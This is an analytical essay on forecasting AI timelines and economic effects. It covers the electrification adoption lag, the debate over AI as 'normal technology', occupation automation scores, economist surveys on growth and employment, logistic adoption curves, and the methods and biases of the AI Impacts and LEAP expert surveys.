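The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of the delay between capability and widespread use in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which sought to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts the comparison. Inventors had produced a light bulb by 1879, yet in 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Steam engines supplied about 80%, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors reached 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

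David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in the gains from electric power to old factories that still worked. Steam and water power reached the machines through heavy shafts and belts. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the existing shafting, which saved little. The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and a manager could alter one department without stopping the others. But this generally required a new factory, and replacing a usable one was rarely profitable.

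Electricity prices fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917 as regional utilities built large power stations. Good investment conditions in the 1920s then encouraged firms to build factories. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output grew more than 5 percentage points a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, compared with less than 1 percentage point a year faster over the previous three decades.

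David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to other prices. Employers became more selective in hiring and reorganised jobs along with the machinery. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted when those events would happen, so even a perfect understanding of electric motors would have left the adoption lag uncertain.

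The adoption figures fit a logistic curve well. Taking 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1919, with a ceiling of 100%, gives

*k* = ln 19 / 19 = 0.155.

The curve then predicts about 82% for 1929, only slightly too high. The start of the lag is harder to date. Electric motors took 35 years to reach half of factory power if the count starts with the first factory motor in 1884, but only 19 years if it starts in 1900. During some of those 35 years, electric power was still too expensive to compete. HLMI already requires machines to be cheaper than people, so a forecaster who added the full 35 years to an HLMI date would count the fall in price twice.

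David thought computers in 1990 were about as far along as electricity had been in 1900. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of his article, reports that about 10% of firms then used computers, 20 years after the microprocessor appeared. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that information technology went on to add 0.65 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the late 1990s, more than 25 years after the microprocessor appeared.

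That was a good prediction, and David later defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* against sceptics who thought the two technologies had little in common. Baily, Byrne and colleagues extend the comparison to generative AI, which they expect to raise productivity, but at a pace that depends on how fast firms adopt it. Still, two cases are a small sample, and economists study them partly because the delay was so striking.

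### The argument that AI will take decades

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most influential argument for a long delay. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change almost everything, but in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their paper, Narayanan says this will happen "over decades".

One forecast divides the path from invention to effect into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. For example, air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are clear to everyone involved. A breakthrough in capabilities would therefore barely change the forecast.

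The newsletter AI as Normal Technology distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI in 2024, but often to transcribe notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

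Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital needs a contract, technicians and training sessions to adopt a sepsis detector, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot on a phone or computer they already have. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using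 AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. AI fits into existing work because people can give it instructions in ordinary language, as they would a junior colleague.

AI might also help firms adopt it by writing the software that connects it to their records, training staff and handling paperwork. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to adopt it fastest, since they have the skills and face little regulation, and then to use more capable AI to overcome obstacles elsewhere. It accepts that adoption would be slower in industry, because factories need robots and new layouts.

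A very capable system could avoid much of the reorganisation by taking over a whole workflow. An insurer that gives AI one step of a claim has to redesign the steps around it, but a new insurer whose AI handles claims from start to finish has no old process to redesign, just as new factories in the 1920s had no old shafting to replace. The new insurer would still need capital, customers and a licence, and it might take years to win business from established firms.

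The evidence partly supports both sides. Use of reasoning models rose sharply from 1% once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change quickly removed a barrier that users had not overcome in a year. But a doctor who has consulted ChatGPT once counts towards the 76%, so that figure is weak evidence of how much medical work AI does. OpenAI was also sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere in 2025, so people were still doing the work of installing AI. The argument for fast adoption is strong for work that one person does on a computer and can check, but weak where a regulator, an insurer or a shortage of equipment limits the pace, as with robotaxis.

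Gradual early effects also wouldn't prove that AI is continuous with past technologies, as oliviahelens points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly, and METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic makes that possibility seem less remote.

### Scoring occupations

Some researchers score occupations to try to identify the jobs AI will affect. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the best-known scores in 2013. They and other researchers judged by hand whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using descriptions of the abilities each requires. Jobs scored low if they depended on handling objects in cluttered places, on creativity or on social skills such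 as persuasion. About 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a score above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne called high risk.

Frey and Osborne's 47% figure was an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. It did not include the time employers would take to adopt the technology, and Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear. Many readers still took the figure as a forecast of job losses.

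*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compared the scores with what happened to American jobs between 2019 and 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's score | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

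Low-risk occupations did best, as expected from their scores. But among high-risk occupations, employment fell 51% for telemarketers (0.99) and rose 131% for fashion and other models (0.98). The averages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size. Without fashion and other models, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average.

This is a weak test of the scores. The pandemic disrupted employment in the middle of the period, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused any of the changes. They also covered only 70 occupations, drawn from a Microsoft study's lists of the 40 most and 40 least suited to AI. That study used 200,000 conversations with Microsoft Copilot to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could help with.

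Microsoft's scores are based on real AI use, but the occupations with high scores didn't shrink either. Employment rose by 4% in the occupations most suited to AI and fell by about 1% in the least suited. AI may have made workers in the first group more productive and so more worth hiring, or demand for their work may have grown for other reasons.

Scores also go out of date. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors an automation risk of only 0.04, because creativity seemed hard to automate. A decade later, Microsoft's study placed them among the occupations most suited to AI.

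A forecaster can use scores to guess which occupations AI will reach first, but scores alone are not enough to forecast employment. If AI halves the labour needed for each legal contract and clients then order twice as many, law firms need as many people as before. To forecast the number of jobs, a forecaster also needs an estimate of when the capability will arrive, an adoption curve and an estimate of how demand responds to a lower price.

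### Growth and employment if AI advances quickly

Karger and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI's capabilities from beliefs about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first in general and then assuming that AI would reach one of three levels by the end of 2030.

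In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms freelance programmers, paralegals, clerks and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might still delay the use of such a capability.

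On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives median forecasts for 2050 and groups the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts". Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Annual growth, general forecast | Annual growth, rapid scenario | Participation, general forecast | Participation, rapid scenario |
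|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' 55% is seven points below the 62% recorded in February 2026. Some of that fall is due to an ageing population, and participation drops to 59.2% even in the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute the other 4.2 points to AI, equivalent to about 11 million people today.

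When economists explained in writing why such capable AI would have only modest effects on growth, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to affect productivity. Shortages of energy, chips and data centres could also limit firms' use of AI. Labour force participation falls only when people neither work nor look for work. The economists expected many workers to change occupation instead, with care and service jobs growing from 46% to 57% of the labour force and unemployment at only 6%.

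Slow adoption alone can't explain the 55%. By 2050, AI in the rapid scenario would have matched human cost and reliability for 20 years, about as long as electric motors took to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. The economists expected generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours by then. They must also be assuming that most people whose work AI takes over will find other paid work. That is possible, because customers may prefer a human carer or teacher and the law may require one, but it is a bold assumption if robots can help in any home.

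The medians also leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' probability distributions for the rapid scenario and found about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. They also found that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it will become. If so, better capability forecasts would resolve only a small part of the disagreement. The finding about disagreement depends on respondents having imagined similar worlds when they read the same scenario.

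The economists' general forecasts of AI use show how much the ceiling of an adoption curve matters. Starting from an estimate that generative AI assisted with 3.35% of working hours in 2024, they expected 10.1% in 2030 and 40% in 2050. A logistic curve through the first two figures with a ceiling of 100% reaches 85% in 2050, whereas a curve through all three has a ceiling of about 42%. The economists were therefore predicting either that AI use will level off while most work is still done without it, or that its spread will slow for some other reason.

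### AI use and employment so far

People have tried AI much faster than they have changed how they work. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers, which cost far more, had reached only 20% after three years. But generative AI was involved in just 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since, and Anthropic's records for early 2026 covered a third of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs. In some software teams, the delay between capability and use has nearly vanished. Spotify said in February 2026 that its best developers had not written a line of code since December.

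The clearest sign that AI has affected employment is among young workers. According to Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI may have caused it. Other research finds that employment in exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 but wages have not fallen, and that the overall mix of occupations has hardly changed.

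The American economy looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* cites the writer Derek Thompson's observation that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Employers announced about 300,000 job cuts in the first four months of the year, half as many as a year earlier. Technology companies made some of those cuts to pay for AI data centres. Such cuts are a poor measure of adoption because a company can dismiss people to pay for data centres without having AI that does their work.

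These figures fit the predictions of a long lag, but they don't rule out a short one. The economists' general forecast implies that the assisted share of working hours would have grown from 3.35% in 2024 to about 5% in 2026. Their forecast for the rapid scenario, which reaches 24% in 2030, implies about 7% in 2026. Estimates for 2024 alone ranged from 0.5% to 3.5%, so surveys can't reliably detect a two-point gap. By 2030 the two forecasts are 14 points apart, which surveys should be able to measure.

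### Adding an adoption curve to a capability date

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do routine office work more cheaply than people in 2032, and wants to know when it will do half of that work. Some firms will have automated the easier parts already, so the forecaster assumes that AI's share in 2032 is 5%. The time it takes to go from a share of *s* to a share of *x* is

lag = [ln(*x* / (*S* − *x*)) − ln(*s* / (*S* − *s*))] / *k*.

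With a ceiling of 100% and electrification's *k* of 0.155, this is ln 19 / 0.155, or 19 years. The economists' forecasts for 2024 to 2030 imply faster adoption, but their dates are probably too early because they concern work that AI assists with, which is easier to achieve than work AI does alone.

| Source of the speed | *k* | Half the work, ceiling of 100% | Half the work, ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
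| Factory electrification, 1900–1919 | 0.155 | 2051 | 2053 |
| Economists' general forecast | 0.196 | 2047 | 2048 |
| Economists' rapid scenario | 0.37 | 2040 | 2041 |

Lowering the ceiling to 80% makes little difference, but if laws or customers reserve more than half of the work for people, AI never reaches the target. If AI starts with only 1% of the work in 2032, the dates in the 100% column move later by about 11, 8 and 4 years.

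The forecaster is unsure of both the capability date and the lag, so the next step is to combine the possible values of each. Each cell gives the year in which AI does half the work and the probability of that combination, assuming the lag does not depend on the capability date. The probabilities are invented.

| Capability date | Lag of 8 years (30%) | Lag of 15 years (40%) | Lag of 30 years (30%) |
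|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (30%) | 2037 (9%) | 2044 (12%) | 2059 (9%) |
| 2032 (40%) | 2040 (12%) | 2047 (16%) | 2062 (12%) |
| 2045 (30%) | 2053 (9%) | 2060 (12%) | 2075 (9%) |

Adding the median lag of 15 years to the median capability date of 2032 gives 2047. But the running total of probability reaches only 49% in 2047 and passes 50% in 2053, so the median for widespread use is six years later than the sum. Using more than three values for each quantity would make the jump less abrupt.

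The lag probably does depend on the capability date. If AI reaches the milestone in 2029 because it has been speeding up its own development, it may soon be good enough to install itself and run whole workflows. The lag would then tend to be shorter when capability arrives earlier, which makes both very early and very late dates for widespread use more likely than in the table. But firms and legislators would have had less time to prepare for AI that arrived in 2029 than for AI that arrived in 2045, which would tend to lengthen the lag after an early arrival.

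## Surveying experts and forecasters

Forecasters rely on judgement when they choose a target time horizon, a first-year chance of success or an adoption speed. A survey shows how widely other people's judgements differ, but the people who run it also affect its headline date when they decide whom to ask, how to word the milestone, whether to ask for years or probabilities, and how to combine answers that may be centuries apart.

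### Choosing the respondents

People at AI companies expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. 91% of the staff, but only 39% of the adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The second gap is harder to interpret, because the two groups have different jobs and much of the work at an AI company is programming. Staff may know about models that the public hasn't seen, but they also chose to work for a company whose success depends on rapid progress.

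AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six of these venues, found email addresses for 92% and wrote to everyone they could. Selecting people by where they have published avoids a weakness of hand-picked panels, where the organisers' opinions can influence who counts as an expert.

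Neither respondents' years in the field nor their citation counts significantly affected their forecasts of HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

### Keeping the question the same

AI Impacts tested its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered, and has barely changed the wording since 2016. Other researchers ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but altered many of the questions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), even the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed, so the 2019 answers don't belong on the same trend line.

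The table gives the dates from three surveys with nearly identical questions. FAOL is the point at which machines could take over every occupation.

| Milestone and probability | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues had similar opinions to the others, so the new respondents probably don't explain the change. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the detailed checks of its methods use the 2023 answers.

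### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts randomly divides its respondents into two halves. It asks one half how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last period is 40 years, because of an old mistake that AI Impacts has kept so that the surveys stay comparable.)

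*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, reports the median answers from 2023.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
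| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely typically answered 20. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years typically answered 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The curves that AI Impacts fitted to the answers show the same twofold difference, reaching 50% after 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the difference comes from how the question was asked.

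A gap of 17 years is larger than the change in HLMI forecasts between 2016 and 2023. Forecasts for narrower milestones also differ depending on whether people give probabilities or years. For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer among people who gave probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of those who gave years expected a 50% chance sooner.

Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question produces more accurate answers, so they give the two equal weight, which is sensible for a survey that uses both. Results from a survey that asks only for years aren't comparable with AI Impacts' combined figures, because asking for years tends to produce earlier dates.

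### Fitting a curve to each answer

Each respondent supplies only three points, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to estimate the probabilities in between. The density of this distribution at time *t* is proportional to

*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*),

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter period. For someone who gave the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a *k* of 1.5 and a *θ* of 17 years work well. The fitted curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after about 5, 20 and 53 years.

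Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. That method treats a change from 50% to 55% the same as one from 94% to 99%, although the second cuts the chance of a later arrival from 6% to 1%. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

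Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he replaced them with flexible curves that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable. A forecaster quoting one respondent should still use the raw answers.

### Combining the curves

Averaging respondents' answers gives a misleading forecast. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. AI Impacts recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, so fewer than one such answer in a hundred is enough to produce a mean that large.

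AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities that respondents' curves give for each year. Differences between very small probabilities barely affect this average. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would fall from 3.2% to 1.0% in this example. But a single answer of 0% can make that mean zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

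Adamczewski uses the median probability for each year. He isn't confident that this improves on the mean, but chose it because taking the median of the years produces the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. He also combines the HLMI and FAOL forecasts with equal weight because he regards them as two descriptions of the same event.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
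|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL median of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's own calculation and differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The combined forecast reaches 80% earlier than either of the separate ones, which pooling the two questions can't explain. When the group's forecast is a mean, a minority who expect automation to take many centuries, or never to happen, can hold it below 80% for a very long time. A median isn't affected by how extreme that minority's forecasts are. It also moves the early part of the curve later, because it gives less weight to the minority who expect automation very soon.

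Adamczewski argues for a single forecast partly because of how people use the survey. He looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier. A combined figure would stop writers from picking whichever date suits them. But the combined figure, 2073, is a compromise between two groups of answers that lie decades apart, and may describe neither. A forecaster is better off quoting both dates until somebody explains why they differ.

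His advice to show how much the experts disagree is easier to accept. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in AI Impacts' chart shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. It became narrower in 2023 because more people answered, not because they agreed more. The respondents may not realise how divided they are, since 44% thought they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI.

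The method of combining answers can also hide how little opinion has changed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answers for the same probabilities, among respondents who gave years, were 2043 and 2073. The dates barely moved in ten years, even though the 2023 survey used a more demanding definition of HLMI. Comparing the earlier survey's 2075 with the averaged 2023 curve, which doesn't reach even 80% until 2110, would wrongly suggest that researchers had become far more doubtful.

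### Why HLMI and FAOL are decades apart

In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 75 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the gap needs an explanation.

Some respondents were certainly careless. In 2023, 196 people gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Others typed a calendar year where the question asked for a number of years. But a few careless people can't move a median from 20 years to 70, and random mistakes wouldn't push the FAOL estimates later in three surveys in a row.

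The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears whether people gave years or probabilities, so that choice can't explain it either. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Another difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. We can test how much this could matter. The mean chance of arrival within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the two milestones are the same event and the assumption explains the whole gap, then

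P(no major disruption) ≤ 12.3 / 34.7 = 35%.

For the assumption to explain the gap, researchers would have to believe that science has about a two in three chance of suffering a disaster within 20 years. The assumption may explain a few years of the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain most of it.

Respondents' other answers cast doubt on another possible explanation, that they thought about physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. Grace and colleagues asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49 and the arts, media and sport with 39. These are mostly desk jobs, although healthcare includes surgeons. Respondents to the survey as a whole also gave even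 odds that a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, two years sooner than it could research and write a high-quality paper on machine learning.

One of the two explanations left after these checks is that respondents may have read FAOL as a forecast of adoption, despite being told to think only about feasibility. The median answers for the two milestones are 50 years apart, which would be a long adoption lag but not an absurd one for the last occupation to be automated. Electric motors took 35 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power.

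The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group was not asked these questions first. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. That would be a reason to trust the FAOL answers more, since both milestones depend on the hardest case and only the FAOL group had to think of one.

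A third estimate from the same survey is closer to HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years. However, this estimate concerns one area at a time and ignores any acceleration. The slowest area, which determines the date of full automation, could take far longer.

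AI Impacts could easily test the question-order explanation by asking a random half of the HLMI group to name the hardest tasks first, and letting a random half of the FAOL group skip the list of jobs. Without such a test, a forecaster shouldn't treat either date as what researchers believe. Many of them probably had no settled view before taking the survey.

### Who answers and who doesn't

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys often point out that only 15% of the people invited took part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this is normal for such a large mailing. One review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that mailings to more than 20,000 people get only about 10%. A comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50 to encourage busy or uninterested people to reply, after a trial in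 which the offer substantially raised the response rate.

Grace also responds to the suspicion that people quit the survey when they saw questions they disliked. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The most-skipped ordinary question asked how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, and even that was answered by 90% of the people who saw it.

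Another objection is that people who worry about AI were more willing to take part. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction, the same as the whole group.

These are good replies to the charge that the survey exaggerates fears of extinction, which Grace was mainly answering. They are a less complete defence of the forecast dates, because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and researchers who consider long-range AI forecasts pointless could have ignored the email for that reason.

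Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of the people who didn't respond had stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks the real figure is lower. Suppose it is right, that all those people would have given HLMI no chance at all within 20 years, and that everyone else who ignored the survey would have answered like the respondents. The mean chance within 20 years would then fall from 34.7% to

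34.7% × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.9) = 31.8%.

That is a small change compared with the effect of asking for years instead of probabilities. Non-response bias could still be large if the majority who did not respond differ from the respondents in some unmeasured way, but the known differences are modest. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the date slightly earlier.

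### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

A more serious objection is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make somebody good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues accept this, citing research in which experts forecast poorly in their own subjects. They also treat the framing effects as evidence that their own results are inaccurate, since at least one answer must be badly wrong if a trivial change of wording doubles the predicted wait.

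They reply that the average of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true when people's errors are independent, because guesses that are too early cancel guesses that are too late. Averaging doesn't remove errors that most respondents share, such as the framing effects. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure the average for each version of the question more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between the two averages.

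AI Impacts replies more convincingly that governments and companies can't avoid guessing. Whoever decides to regulate a technology, or to leave it alone, already assumes something about its future, and thousands of informed guesses may be better than that one unstated guess. Grace recommends treating the dates as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful study. Used this way, the survey is useful mainly as evidence that researchers disagree enormously and that few rule out early dates.

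Surveys can instead ask people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, but that record may not carry over to AI. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI experts did.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results can't simply come from a change in who replied. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute confirmed the shift among the 264 people who answered both times. Superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did.

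In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

LEAP relies on the panel's own verdict on whether AGI has arrived, so it doesn't need a test for AGI, which would be hard to design. But respondents then have to predict other people's opinions. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 because they think their colleagues will take time to be convinced.

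Forecasts of this kind are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, LEAP asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress came closest to the truth, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* objected. The two figures can differ greatly. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would all put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability of a majority.

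The dates of 2050 and 2047 apply only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Since the median chance of that is 80%, an unconditional chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%.

The median expert's conditional forecast is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 converts these to unconditional probabilities, so the unconditional forecast reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, in about 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' conditional forecast of 50% by 2047 becomes 40%, so their unconditional median is also later than their conditional one.

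This is only an approximation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. In this invented panel of three, each person gives the same chance of AGI before 2100 in both cases. The three answers to the second question are also the same in both cases, but who gives which answer changes.

| Panellist | Before 2100 | By 2050 if before 2100, case 1 | By 2050 overall, case 1 | By 2050 if before 2100, case 2 | By 2050 overall, case 2 |
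|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% | 50% | 48% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% | 20% | 6% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% | 50% | 48% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40% in both cases, but the median panellist's unconditional forecast is 16% in the first and 48% in the second. An analyst with the individual answers could avoid this problem by calculating each panellist's unconditional forecast and then taking the median.

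LEAP's conditional median is 2050, which is surprisingly late compared with 2043 for the AI Impacts respondents who gave years for HLMI. Several differences between the surveys would suggest an earlier date for LEAP. Its milestone excludes physical work and allows a higher cost, and its experts answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. It also asked for dates, which leads to earlier forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys. LEAP's median may be later partly because it surveyed different people, sets a specific standard for every occupation and requires most of a panel to agree.

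The experts give late dates for AGI even though they don't expect AI to stall soon. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Extending the recent trend gives a horizon of a full work-year at about the same time. The experts put AGI some 20 years after the eight-hour horizon, so they must expect the trend to slow, or believe that an AI that succeeds at long software tasks could still be far from able to do every office job. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found a similar split between methods. Models based on computing power gave central dates in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey they cited gave 2047.

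## Scoring forecasts and combining the methods

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether LEAP's dates for it are right. Forecasters can still build a track record by predicting nearer-term events.

### Scoring a forecast before its date arrives

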